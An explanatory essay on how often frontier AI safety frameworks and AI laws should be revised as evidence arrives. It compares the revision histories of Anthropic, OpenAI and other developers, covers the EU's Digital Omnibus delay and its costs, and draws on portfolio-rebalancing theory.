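# How often AI safety policies should be revised as evidence arrives

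## What AI safety policies are and how often they have been revised

A frontier safety framework is a published policy in which an AI developer explains how it will assess and limit catastrophic risks from its most capable models. The *Preparedness Framework* of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, covers the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, issued its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), in September 2023. At the 2024 AI Seoul Summit, a group of companies promised to publish such frameworks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) counted twelve that had done so and six that had not. The frameworks began as voluntary promises, but California can now fine a large developer up to $1 million for each violation of its own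 framework.

An AI safety policy reflects what its writers knew about AI models when they wrote it, and the models change within months. Revising the policy takes work, forces other people to adjust, and can look like going back on a promise, but leaving it alone keeps an outdated rule in force. Finance has a well-developed theory for a similar problem. An investor who pays a fee on every trade does best to ignore small departures from the ideal portfolio and trade only when a departure grows large. Whether AI developers and governments should be as patient depends partly on what they do when they "update" a safety policy and how often they have done it so far.

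### Thresholds and if-then commitments

These policies center on capability thresholds, which are levels of model ability at which the policy calls for stronger safeguards. For example, the first threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) concerns models that could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain a chemical or biological weapon and use it to catastrophic effect. Anthropic plans to maintain a set of protections called ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3) for models past that threshold. These include classifiers, which are separate programs that screen conversations for dangerous content, and access controls that exempt trusted users from this screening. Anthropic also pays outsiders who find ways around the classifiers, and it guards the model against theft.

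A higher threshold covers novel weapons whose consequences might match or exceed those of COVID-19. A model reaches it when a well-funded team could use the model in place of one of the few hundred specialists in the world who could guide the development of such a weapon. For models that reach this threshold, Anthropic plans to extend protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to a wider range of uses. It also recommends that the whole industry adopt security that would probably stop even well-resourced attackers.

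AI safety policies set conditional rules. In the ideal form described by Stelling and colleagues, if a measure of risk reaches one level, a measure of protection must reach another, and a developer that cannot manage this stops development or deployment until it can. Such a rule can adapt a good deal to new evidence without being reworded. For example, a rule for models that can help a novice build a weapon starts to apply when a model gains that ability, and its wording remains sound.

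Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable. Since version 3.0, released in February 2026, Anthropic has separated its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry and has declined to promise that it will follow those recommendations if other companies do not. People still dispute this change.

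### Monitoring, reviewing, acting and revising

Companies and reporters use the word "updating" for at least four activities. They differ in cost, and only one of them alters the policy.

Monitoring means gathering evidence about what models can do and how well safeguards hold. Microsoft, for instance, commits to retesting its models at least every six months, because new tools and fine-tuning can add to a model's abilities after its initial training. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, dated August 18, 2026, reported preliminary evidence that Astra, then unreleased, might meet the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity in the company's framework.

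Monitoring evidence rarely settles by itself whether a threshold has been crossed. One of Anthropic's thresholds concerns AI systems that double the pace of AI progress. METR, a nonprofit evaluator with which Anthropic shared private data, thought it plausible in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the company's models had crossed this threshold by July 2026. Anthropic's August report had put the acceleration below a factor of two. According to Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from Anthropic's private figures, and most of the researchers involved at both organizations leaned toward thinking the models had not crossed the threshold. The calculated factor is so close to two that reasonable people can disagree about whether they had.

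Reviewing a policy means checking whether its text still fits the evidence. In version 2.1 of the RSP, Anthropic committed to reconsider all its capability thresholds each time it moved up to a new set of safeguards. A review can end with a decision to change nothing, which a changelog doesn't record. The public record therefore understates how often developers review their policies, and outsiders can't work out by how much. Compliance audits are separate from reviews. About once a year, Anthropic commissions a third party to check whether the company followed the RSP's procedures, but this audit doesn't assess how good the procedures are.

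Acting means doing what the existing policy calls for. By September 1, OpenAI had run further tests on Astra. *Path to Astra* reports that the model was OpenAI's first to meet the Critical threshold and that it needed stronger safeguards. OpenAI reached that conclusion under the framework it already had.

Something similar happened at Anthropic in November. On November 10, it disclosed in an amendment to its share prospectus that it had determined its AI research threshold to be met. It based this on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress, which the policy's wording ("observe or expect") allows. Zinner looked for a separate announcement and found none. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported that on November 30 the company paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security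 measures could keep up. Anthropic did not issue a new version of the RSP with either step. It had already made clear in version 3.1 that it could pause whenever it thought fit, so the pause needed no new text.

Revising a policy means changing its text. Under the current RSP, Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member in charge of the policy, propose a change. The board approves it after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body. The company publishes the new text, with a record of the changes, by the day it takes effect. In August 2026, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was rewriting its Preparedness Framework after Astra came near the Critical level. The evidence about that model also led to more testing and stronger safeguards, which a list of the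 framework's versions would not show.

It is sometimes hard to tell whether a company is following its policy or revising it. In October 2024, Anthropic reviewed its first year under the RSP and reported several departures from the letter of the policy. In one case, staff had replaced the placeholder tasks in a test of model autonomy with tasks that Anthropic considered a stronger test. The policy could be read as requiring a formal amendment for that change, which would make it an unapproved revision.

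### The policy gap

The policy gap is the distance between the policy in force and the policy that current evidence would recommend. Suppose, as a simplification, that all policies lie on a single scale of strictness. Let $p$ be the policy in force and $p^*$ the policy the evidence recommends. The gap is

$$g = p^* - p,$$

which is positive when the policy in force is too lax and negative when it is too strict. Monitoring brings in evidence, and new evidence can move $p^*$. A review is an attempt to estimate $g$. Acting under the existing text moves neither $p$ nor $p^*$, however much it changes what the company does. Revising moves $p$.

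Real policies have many clauses, and some can be too lax while others are too strict. Anthropic's first RSP, for example, required ASL-3 safeguards for a model that showed early signs of autonomous replication (the ability to copy itself and keep itself running). Anthropic later decided that abilities at the level it had first specified did not warrant those safeguards, and in version 2.0 it made the threshold a checkpoint that prompts more testing. Nobody observes $p^*$ directly. METR and Anthropic found it hard to tell whether models had crossed thresholds that were already written down, and deciding where the thresholds should be is harder.

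The gap $g$ opens when evidence shows that a policy's drafters described the wrong ability, attached the wrong safeguard, or missed the danger altogether. If they foresaw a new ability and attached the right safeguards to it, the model can gain that ability while $g$ stays at zero. How quickly a policy needs to change therefore depends on how much its drafters anticipated, not only on how fast the technology moves.

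### Nine versions of one policy

Anthropic keeps the most detailed public record of revisions, with a changelog at the end of its policy and marked-up comparisons for most later versions.

| Version | In force from | Days since previous version | Main changes | Kind of revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | September 19, 2023 | n/a | First version | n/a |
| 2.0 | October 15, 2024 | 392 | New capability thresholds; safeguards described by outcome; new internal reports | Rewrite |
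| 2.1 | March 31, 2025 | 167 | New threshold for help to state weapons programs; AI research threshold split in two | Substantive change |
| 2.2 | May 14, 2025 | 44 | More kinds of insider excluded from the ASL-3 security standard | Substantive change |
| 3.0 | February 24, 2026 | 286 | Company plans separated from industry recommendations; Risk Reports and Roadmaps introduced | Rewrite |
| 3.1 | April 2, 2026 | 37 | Clearer AI research threshold; freedom to pause stated openly | Clarification |
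| 3.2 | April 29, 2026 | 27 | Long-Term Benefit Trust gains powers over external review | Substantive change |
| 3.3 | May 26, 2026 | 27 | Threshold for novel weapons revised; off-cycle risk updates refined | Substantive change |
| 3.4 | July 8, 2026 | 43 | AI research threshold revised again; new rules on who sees full Risk Reports and on disclosing redactions | Substantive change |

The labels in the last column are judgments, and some differ from Anthropic's own. Version 2.1 added a threshold and dropped a commitment to define the tests for each safety level before models reached the level below, though Anthropic described it as minor updates that clarified the text. Version 2.2, which Anthropic called a minor revision to a footnote, changed which attackers the security standard had to withstand. It extended an exclusion that had covered only highly sophisticated insiders working for a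 state to all sophisticated insiders. Anthropic argued that few employees could steal a model and that the weapons danger came mostly from large numbers of users getting past the safeguards. It may well be right, but the change was substantive. Version 3.1 was the hardest to label, because Anthropic considered it mostly clarification but conceded that the new definition of the AI research threshold involved some substantive changes.

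The average interval between versions is 128 days and the median is about 44, but neither describes the record well because the intervals vary so much. The two rewrites were versions 2.0, which came 392 days after version 1.0, and 3.0, which came 497 days after that. Four of the eight revisions came in the next 134 days. The text has not changed since July 2026. Anthropic updated its policy page on December 2 and still listed version 3.4 as the latest. By December 5 that version had been in force for 150 days, longer than any of the four previous intervals. That period included both the November determination on AI research and the pause in releases.

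Anthropic does not cite a particular model's test results in any entry of its policy's changelog. It released version 3.1 after readers commented that two passages were unclear. It wrote version 3.3 to make the weapons threshold better match the danger it had in mind, and it changed the AI research threshold in version 3.4 after further questions came up in discussion. For version 3.0, it cited a collective action problem: risk depends on what every developer does, and a company that paused alone might let the least careful developers set the pace of development. The revision most closely tied to technical change was version 2.0, in which Anthropic replaced some fixed testing methods because new research could make them outdated.

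The changelog may be incomplete, since a company can have a worrying test result in mind and leave it out. Taken at face value, though, the entries describe people finding faults in their own drafting, mostly soon after a rewrite, and changing their minds about threats and competitors. An investor's portfolio drifts because market prices move, so the comparison has to allow for how much of the RSP's change came from its writers working out what they had meant to say.

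Anthropic also changes some of its plans without issuing a new version of the RSP. The Roadmap introduced in version 3.0 contains dated safety goals, which the company can complete, replace or drop without revising the RSP. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that in October 2026 the company retired a goal on testing its own safeguards after meeting it ahead of the January 2027 target. A further policy on the pace of AI development is due by January 15, 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026). That policy could greatly change what Anthropic does while the RSP stays at version 3.4.

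### The record at other developers

Other large developers have published fewer versions.

| Developer | Document | Dated versions |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework | December 2023 (Beta); April 15, 2025; rewrite under way in August 2026 |
| OpenAI | Frontier Governance Framework | May 28, 2026 |
| Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework | May 2024; February 2025 (2.0); September 2025 (3.0) |
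| Meta | Frontier AI Framework | February 2025 |

OpenAI's first framework, summarized in AGORA's *OpenAI Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, limited the development and deployment of models according to their level of risk and set up an advisory group to oversee safety decisions. The company replaced it after about sixteen months. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (OpenAI, 2025) describes the new text as focusing more sharply on the risks that matter most and setting stronger requirements for reducing them. Fortune (2025) pointed out that OpenAI had previously ruled out releasing any model above "medium" risk. Under the new framework, it would consider releasing a high-risk model once it had taken appropriate steps, and even a critical-risk one if a rival had already released something similar. Both descriptions are accurate, because the revision tightened some rules and loosened others.

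The Beta version also provided for a workstream to find and add new categories of risk, and it acknowledged that its list was almost certainly incomplete. Stelling and colleagues found no such process in the later version. This loss matters for revision because searching for unlisted risks is how a developer would discover that its policy omits a risk nobody was measuring.

OpenAI's other document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, explains how the company's practices line up with legal requirements in California and the European Union. The news site TokenFeed dates it to May 28, 2026. OpenAI expects to update it as models, tests and regulations develop. Its table of contents lists a chapter on managing changes, with separate headings for assessing the framework and for updating and approving it, which is much the same distinction as the one between reviewing and revising.

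Meta has committed to updating its framework based on what it observes in deployed models, and it allows for adding new areas of risk. Google DeepMind was more guarded in version 3.0, writing that its safety cases, the structured arguments that a model is safe enough, "may be updated if deemed necessary" by monitoring after release. Anthropic calls the RSP a living document and promises to update it continually, but the governance section gives no timetable. The developers agree that their policies should change with the evidence, but they say much less about how much evidence it takes. Government rules sometimes fix the timing of a review for them.

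### How twelve frameworks scored

Stelling and colleagues, most of them at the nonprofit SaferAI, published the fullest comparison of these documents in December 2025. They assessed twelve frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups, covering how a company identifies risks, analyzes them, reduces them, and governs the process. Two researchers first scored each criterion from 0% for no mention to 100% for exemplary treatment, and two others then checked the scores for consistency.

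The scores were low. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33%, the Emirati company G42 with 24%, Meta with 21% and Google DeepMind with 20%. The median was 18%, and Cohere came last with 8%. The researchers calculated that a company adopting the industry's best provision on each criterion would score 54%, so most frameworks could improve considerably by copying provisions that competitors have already written. The gap was widest in governance, where the combined best practices would score 75% and the median company scored 20%.

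These figures measure written policies, so a careful company with a thin policy would score badly, and one that made good promises but broke them would score well. The researchers give the example of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which committed in its framework to sharing evaluation results and then released its Grok 4 model without the usual report. They checked whether a company described a process but could not check whether the process was any good. The paper discloses that SaferAI had helped write G42's framework, which is relevant to G42's third-place ranking.

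Two of the twelve companies, xAI and Google DeepMind, revised their frameworks during the study, so the researchers could score both versions. They concluded that both companies had weakened some commitments without clear justification. Between its February 2025 draft and its final version in August, xAI dropped a commitment to have outside experts test its safeguards and replaced a promise to notify law enforcement immediately with a statement that it "may notify" them. It also removed specific capability thresholds. Grok 4, released in July, had exceeded the draft's thresholds on cybersecurity tests.

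Google DeepMind made several changes to its safety policy between versions 2.0 and 3.0. Version 3.0 dropped the list of the kinds of evidence that monitoring after release should draw on and referred only to monitoring in general. It replaced three named oversight councils with an "appropriate governance function." In a threshold for AI research, it replaced a doubling over the rates of 2020 to 2024 with substantial acceleration over historical rates. It also allowed the company to consider how much risk a model adds relative to competitors' models when deciding whether to deploy it, which version 2.0 had not allowed.

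How much this proves depends on the scoring, which favors firm and specific wording, so a company that replaces a precise clause with a general one loses points whatever its reasons. The same criteria would presumably have marked down parts of version 2.0 of Anthropic's RSP, which dropped a fixed sixfold safety buffer because the science of testing could not yet support such a number. The researchers accept that some of the changes may reflect learning, and that practice inside the companies may not have changed at all. They object that xAI and Google DeepMind gave outsiders no way to tell. A later edition of the paper contrasts this with version 3.0 of the RSP, where Anthropic gave up its commitment to pause unilaterally but explained why at length. The explanation makes the change easier to judge, but it does not make the new text any stronger. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis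 from a research institute on AI governance, includes the worry that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

### What a count of versions cannot show

Revision counts are a crude measure of responsiveness because they weight small and large changes equally. Anthropic has revised its policy eight times in under three years, far more than anyone else, but that total includes both version 2.2, which amended a footnote, and version 3.0, which replaced the whole policy. Automated counts are worse because they can also include changes to a web page that leave the policy unchanged. ConductAtlas (2026), which tracks changes to companies' policy pages, logged a new version of OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework page in September 2026 after a "Loading…" indicator disappeared from it.

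A low count is just as hard to interpret, because vague rules take longer to become outdated. Google DeepMind's comparison with the years 2020 to 2024 would eventually have needed attention as the baseline became less meaningful, while "historical rates" can stay in a policy indefinitely. A developer could avoid almost all revisions by writing a policy so general that no evidence could contradict it. The policy gap would then be small only because hardly anyone could say what the policy required.

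Frequent revision can also be read in two ways. Anthropic changed its AI research threshold in version 3.1 and again 97 days later in version 3.4. The company may have been responding quickly to problems as it found them, or it may not yet have decided what it wanted to measure. Its admission that the threshold had "proven difficult to operationalize" is consistent with both. The direction of successive changes would be better evidence than their number. Repeated narrowing of the same definition suggests that the company is getting closer to a workable one, while a revision that undoes the previous one suggests that it acted too soon.

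The scores allow one rough check on whether policies with more versions have better text. When Stelling and colleagues assessed the policies, Anthropic's was in its fourth version and OpenAI's was in its second, and their scores differed by one percentage point.

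## What a revision costs the rule-maker and those who must comply

Under Anthropic's current procedure, changing one footnote of the RSP takes the same approvals as rewriting the whole policy. Staff have to draft the text and agree on it before the board sees it. After a change is approved, everyone who works under the policy has to learn the new version, even those whose jobs it doesn't affect.

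Rebuilding safeguards and tests can take much longer. Anthropic had to fit its ASL-3 classifiers into the systems that serve Claude to customers, keep them cheap enough to run, and help customers whose legitimate requests were blocked. It also had to work with the other companies that offer Claude on their platforms so that they ran the same protections. If a revision changed what the classifiers are supposed to stop, Anthropic would have to repeat much of that work. Similarly, when a developer redefines a capability threshold, its old test may no longer measure the right thing. The developer would then have to run a new test on both old and new models to compare them.

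A revision can also waste work that companies have already done. A company that has hired compliance staff or redesigned a product to satisfy a rule can't get most of that money back if the rule changes. Economists call such costs sunk. They are a poor reason to keep a bad rule, since the money is gone either way. But to avoid such losses, a company that expects a new version soon may delay complying with the current one, and may delay other investments too. Finally, a revision can reduce others' trust in the rule-maker's commitments.

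### Three cost shapes

How often a rule-maker should revise a policy depends partly on how the cost of a revision grows with its size $s$, the distance the revision moves the policy.

| Shape | Cost | AI example | Best response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed per revision | $F$ | Board approval of a new version of the RSP | Ignore small gaps, then close all or most of a large one |
| Proportional to size | $cs$ | Registering AI systems one by one in a public database | Ignore small gaps, then move only far enough to get back inside the inaction band |
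| Rising faster than size | $ks^2$, for instance | Adopting dozens of technical standards at once | Start early and move in small steps |

Whether splitting a change into two equal revisions saves money depends on how the cost grows with the size of the change. With a fixed cost, two revisions cost $2F$, twice as much as one. With a proportional cost, splitting makes no difference. With the squared cost, each half costs $k(s/2)^2$, so the two together cost $ks^2/2$, half as much as a single revision.

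Revisions are harder to comply with when they require scarce specialists or have to happen fast. *Digital fitness check*, a paper from the Federation of German Industries (BDI), warns that companies will depend on up to 35 technical standards under European AI law, and that implementing a single standard typically takes at least 12 months. A company given six months to implement them all would need the same few specialists on every standard at once. AI developers probably face the same problem with security. Keeping out state-backed attackers takes far more effort than keeping out criminals, and a developer ordered to manage it within a year might have to stop most other work.

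Most revisions involve all three kinds of cost, but the proportions depend on who bears them. The fixed cost is a few senior people's time for Anthropic, while for a legislature it includes months of negotiation.

### What the Digital Omnibus changed

The fullest public record of such costs comes from the AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, which entered into force in August 2024, with its duties starting in stages. The heaviest duties concern "high-risk" systems, whose makers must manage risks, document the system and provide for human oversight. Some of these systems serve sensitive purposes, such as screening job applicants or scoring credit. Others are built into products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices.

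In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed these duties. The start date for sensitive uses moved back sixteen months, from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027. The date for AI in regulated products moved back twelve months, from August 2, 2027 to August 2, 2028, according to a table by FEDIL, the Luxembourg industry federation. The amendment took effect on July 27, six days before the first duties had been due to start.

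European lawmakers said they delayed the rules because standards bodies had not finished the technical standards that tell companies how to comply, and many member states had not named the authorities that would enforce the rules. The lawmakers had evidence that companies could not yet meet the duties at a reasonable cost, but no new evidence that the duties were too strict. They did not argue that high-risk AI had turned out to be safer than they had thought.

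The same regulation made many other changes, some of which tightened the law. It banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. It gave the Commission's AI Office more power to supervise systems built on general-purpose models. It extended some privileges of small companies to somewhat larger ones, called small mid-caps. It also softened a duty on AI literacy. Companies must now take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, but no longer have to ensure that it reaches a sufficient level.

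The Commission had originally proposed tying the dates to the availability of standards or other aids. The duties would have applied six months after the Commission confirmed that these were available for sensitive uses and twelve months after for products, with December 2027 and August 2028 as the latest possible dates. The German AI Association (2026) objected that companies could not plan around a date that the Commission might trigger. Lawmakers kept the latest dates and dropped the trigger. Companies now know when to be ready, but the dates will hold even if the standards arrive early or late, unless lawmakers amend the Act again.

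### The official savings

The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025) estimated that the proposal would save between €297.2 million and €433.2 million a year.

| Proposed change | Estimated saving per year | What lawmakers adopted |
|---|---|---|
| Replace companies' duty on AI literacy with a duty on governments | €222.75 million | A softer duty on companies |
| Delay the high-risk rules | €68–204 million | The delay, with fixed dates |
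| Move some supervision to the AI Office | €3.7 million | The move, with exceptions |
| Ease paperwork for small mid-caps | €2.5 million | Wider privileges for small mid-caps |
| Stop registering systems exempt from the high-risk rules | €148,500 | Simpler registration |

The literacy duty makes up half to three quarters of the total, and lawmakers kept a version of it. The estimate also rests on little evidence. The Commission assumed that about 222,750 companies would save an average of €1,000 each.

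The figure for the delay comes from a Commission survey of companies that had pledged to follow parts of the AI Act early. The survey asked how much a lack of standards would raise compliance costs. Of the 44 respondents, 20% expected an increase of over 80%, 13% expected 50–80%, 27% expected 20–50%, and the rest could not give a figure. The Commission derived an average increase of 34% from these answers and applied it to earlier estimates of €200–600 million a year for compliance and verification.

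That average can be reproduced by taking the middle of each range, using 80% for the highest group, and counting everyone who gave no figure as expecting no increase. Leaving those respondents out would raise both results by two thirds, the average to about 57% and the saving to roughly €113–340 million. The figures also come from 44 companies that prepared early, which may not resemble other companies.

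The total leaves out the costs of adapting to the amendment. The Commission wrote that these "could not always be quantified" and expected them to be limited. The Jacques Delors Centre's *The EU's Digital Omnibus is heading in the wrong direction* (2026) criticizes the Commission for counting only savings, and points out that companies which had already adapted to the old rules might have to pay again. The law firm Garrigues wrote in *The AI Digital Omnibus Regulation has been published* that many organizations would have to revisit their compliance plans, even though most of the changes relax the rules. If each of the 222,750 companies spent one hour reading the amendment, at the €40 an hour that the Commission uses elsewhere, the cost would be about €8.9 million, more than three times the expected saving for small mid-caps.

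The revision also took the rule-maker time and work. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) lists 718 responses to a first set of consultations, 513 to a call for evidence and 106 from a panel of small companies, though these also covered data and cybersecurity law. The final text was published eight months after the proposal. The Commission saved some work by skipping a full impact assessment, on the grounds that the changes were technical and there were no policy options worth comparing. That reasoning is hard to accept, since lawmakers later chose between a triggered date and a fixed one.

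### Who had prepared, and who gained from the delay

Most companies had done little to prepare. Deloitte's *AI Act Survey 2024* (2024) found that 26.2% of the German companies surveyed had begun to prepare and 48.6% had not seriously engaged with the law. About a year before the original deadline, Vienna.at reported a survey by CRIF, EY and Business Circle in which 64% of companies had taken few measures or none, although 73% saw a high or very high need to change their existing AI systems. The delay therefore helped many companies that were behind, but it reduced the advantage that others had paid for by preparing on time.

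The best argument for the delay is that the standards companies were supposed to follow did not exist yet. Companies could have tried to comply without them, but they would have paid more for legal advice and outside assessment, and some would have guessed wrong. In a Commission consultation, 77.5% of the companies developing AI named the timetable as their main difficulty. Consumer groups and other critics replied that a delay would discourage companies from investing in compliance. Agustín Reyna, head of the European consumer organization BEUC, called the proposal deregulation that benefited Big Tech almost exclusively (Euronews, 2025).

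A more specific objection is that systems launched during the delay can escape the rules. Soares (2026) explained in *EU's AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight* that the high-risk rules don't apply to systems already on the market when the duties begin, unless the maker changes them significantly. A hiring tool launched in November 2027 could therefore stay outside the rules indefinitely, though systems meant for public authorities must comply by the end of 2030. Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the European Parliament, warned that this rewards companies for launching their riskiest systems early, because those systems carry the most obligations.

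The final text still gives companies a reason to rush systems to market before the deadline. A company that has lawfully sold one unit of a system by then can keep selling others of the same type and model if the design doesn't change. Lawmakers could have postponed the duties but required systems launched in the meantime to comply from the new date. That would have addressed the complaint about missing standards without encouraging companies to rush.

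### What uncertainty does to investment

Companies began to react to the Omnibus long before it became law. In January 2026, Bertuzzi reported in *What the EU AI Act delay means for the industry* that the proposal alone was creating legal uncertainty and slowing investment in compliance. Experts told him that companies might still do better to prepare, because early movers gain an advantage. SMEunited, a federation of small businesses, had insisted that its members need stable rules to plan and invest, according to EUbusiness.

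Economists have measured this kind of waiting outside AI. In *Measuring Economic Policy Uncertainty* (2016), Scott Baker, Nicholas Bloom and Steven Davis built an index by counting articles in ten leading American newspapers that mentioned the economy, uncertainty and some aspect of policy. They checked the computer's count against human readings of about 12,000 articles. When the index rose, companies that depended more on government spending had more volatile share prices and cut investment and hiring more than companies that depended on it less.

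The three economists also estimated that, across the whole economy, a rise in the index as large as the one between 2005–06 and 2011–12 preceded falls of about 6% in investment, 1.1% in industrial production and 0.35% in employment. These figures don't isolate the effect of unstable rules, because recessions and political crises tend to raise uncertainty and reduce investment at the same time. The comparison between companies is more convincing, but it concerns government spending more than regulation.

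Tariffs offer a cleaner test. Before China joined the World Trade Organization in 2001, its exporters paid ordinary American tariffs, but the United States had to renew that treatment every year. Kyle Handley and Nuno Limão, in *Policy Uncertainty, Trade, and Welfare* (2017), calculated that losing this treatment in 2000 would have raised the average tariff from about 4% to 31%. The United States then made the treatment permanent, which removed the threat of that increase but barely changed the tariffs exporters paid.

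Handley and Limão compared products by how far their tariffs could have risen. Exports grew faster for products that had faced larger potential increases, and removing the threat of those increases accounted for over a third of the growth in Chinese exports to the United States between 2000 and 2005. They attribute this to the sunk costs of entering a foreign market, which give a company reason to wait until it knows what tariffs it will face. In an earlier paper, they found a similar pattern when Portugal joined the European Community in 1986.

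These percentages shouldn't be applied to AI, because Chinese exporters feared one well-defined loss, whereas a revised safety policy can make a company's position better or worse. AI developers in a race also may not wait. But the same mechanism applies to compliance work, since much of the money spent on it can't be recovered. Delay may even do more harm there, because the companies in the economic studies put off factories and exports, while those that Bertuzzi described put off spending on compliance with a safety law. If Lagodinsky is right, some also had a reason to launch products sooner.

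### Whether to compensate those who lose

Rule-makers often soften a change by exempting existing products, phasing in the new rule or compensating those it harms. In *An Economic Analysis of Legal Transitions* (1986), the legal scholar Louis Kaplow argued against most relief of this kind. If a better technology makes a factory obsolete, the government normally lets the owner bear the loss, and the prospect of that loss makes investors careful about what they build. Kaplow saw no general reason to treat a loss from a new law differently.

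Compensating companies for losses from a rule change works like free insurance. Suppose a company is considering a factory whose emissions the government may later ban. If it expects to bear the loss, it will build a cleaner factory or none. It has less reason to consider the ban if it expects compensation, because it can keep the profits in the meantime and pass the loss to taxpayers. Exempting existing factories has a similar effect, and sometimes encourages companies to build before the ban begins.

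The Omnibus fits this argument. A company that ignored the AI Act in 2025 because it expected the deadline to slip was right about the delay, and its managers may ignore the December 2027 deadline for the same reason. Frontier developers would face the same temptation if governments exempted every model released before a threshold changed.

Kaplow's reasoning is strongest when companies can foresee a change and the change is an improvement. Neither condition fully holds here. A company could foresee in 2024 that it would need to document its hiring software, but it could not know what a standard not yet written would require. And if lawmakers loosen a rule for bad reasons, society gains nothing from companies having predicted it. The argument therefore supports relief only for what companies could not have anticipated, which is less than the Omnibus gave them.

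### Batching

Rule-makers can spread the fixed cost of a revision over several changes by making them together. In the mid-2000s, the British government began bringing most new domestic regulations for business into force on two days a year, April 6 and October 1, which it called common commencement dates. A company could then check for new rules twice a year and retrain its staff once for several changes. Companies also knew when the rules were unlikely to change. The government allowed exceptions for urgent rules.

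Anthropic's recent history shows the trade-off. It published versions 3.1, 3.2, 3.3 and 3.4 of the RSP between April 2 and July 8, 2026. If each revision had the same fixed cost $F$, holding all the changes until July 8 would have saved $3F$. But the changes in version 3.1 would have waited 97 days, those in 3.2 would have waited 70, and those in 3.3 would have waited 43. If $w_1$, $w_2$ and $w_3$ are the daily costs of going without each set of changes, batching would have been worthwhile only if

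$$3F > 97w_1 + 70w_2 + 43w_3.$$

Each day of delay in fixing wording that readers found unclear probably mattered little, but a delay in revising the threshold on novel weapons could have mattered a lot if a model had come close to that threshold in June. Batching the changes was also possible only if Anthropic knew in April what it would want to change by July, or was willing to wait and find out.

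Combining an urgent change with a disputed one can also delay the urgent change or rush the disputed one. DIGITALEUROPE's *AI omnibus a necessary pause to enable real simplification* (2026) asked lawmakers to pass the delay separately because the trade association feared they would otherwise rush the rest. In February 2025, as ERT's *Joint industry statement on the AI omnibus* recalled, the Commission had made a separate proposal to postpone sustainability rules, and lawmakers adopted it within about two months. The AI delay instead had to wait for agreement on the rest of the Omnibus, and companies didn't have a final text until nine days before the original deadline. A fixed calendar for ordinary changes, with a separate route for urgent ones, would avoid most of these problems.

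### What developers would have to publish

Estimates of the cost of complying with the AI Act vary widely. The Commission's staff put the theoretical maximum at around €10,000 for companies that follow standard business procedures, plus €3,000–7,500 for verification in some cases. The industry statement published by the European Round Table for Industry (ERT) uses figures of €319,000 and €600,000. The larger figure includes dedicated compliance staff, outside certification and managers' time. The estimates differ partly because each side counts different things, but the Commission also conceded that no reliable calculations existed, because most of the law had not yet begun to apply.

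Even less information is available on what it costs to revise frontier safety frameworks. Anthropic's changelog gives dates and reasons for each version, but not the hours or money spent. No other large developer appears to have published such figures. Anyone who claims that these policies change too often or too rarely is therefore weighing the benefits of revision against a guess at its costs.

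A developer could fill much of this gap without revealing anything dangerous. For each version, it would need to publish the staff hours spent on drafting, approval and training, and the cost of rebuilding or rerunning evaluations. It would also need to report how long after board approval new safeguards began working, what earlier work it abandoned, and which projects waited for the new text. The same record should include reviews that ended without a revision, since they take time too. The developer could give ranges where exact numbers are commercially sensitive.

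With a rough measure of the size of each revision, such as the number of obligations it altered, outsiders could then fit a simple equation:

$$\text{cost} = F + cs + ks^2.$$

With estimates of $F$, $c$ and $k$, the developer could tell which shape dominates, and so whether to save up its changes or make them in small steps. Anthropic's eight revisions are few for estimating three numbers, and to pool them with other companies' revisions, the companies would have to agree on how to measure the size of a change.

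## Why trading costs lead investors to leave small deviations alone

Investors usually know roughly what a trade will cost, so economists have been able to calculate when one is worth making. In the simplest version of the problem, an investor divides their wealth between stocks, which are risky, and a bank account that pays fixed interest. The economist Robert Merton solved this problem for free trading in 1969, as Lai and Lim explain in *Singular Stochastic Control in Optimal Investment and Hedging*. If the average return and volatility of stocks never change, the investor should always keep the same share of their wealth in stocks:

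$$w = \frac{\mu}{\gamma\sigma^2}.$$

Here $\mu$ is the average return on stocks minus the interest rate, $\sigma$ is the volatility of stocks, and $\gamma$ measures how much the investor dislikes risk.

Market prices keep moving the actual share away from this target. Suppose an investor who wants 60% in stocks has $60 in stocks and $40 in the bank. If stocks rise by 20%, the investor has $72 in stocks out of $112, or 64%. The drift can become large over decades if the investor never rebalances, meaning trades back toward the target. *Empirical Analysis of Rebalancing Strategies* (2012), by NBIM, the arm of Norway's central bank that manages the country's sovereign wealth fund, shows that a portfolio with 60% in stocks in January 1970 would have had 78.9% in stocks by August 2000 without rebalancing.

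An investor who wanted to stay exactly on target would have to trade continuously. In Merton's model, the amount traded would be infinite over any period, however short. That does no harm when trading is free, but even a tiny charge on each trade would use up all the investor's money.

### Why small deviations do little harm

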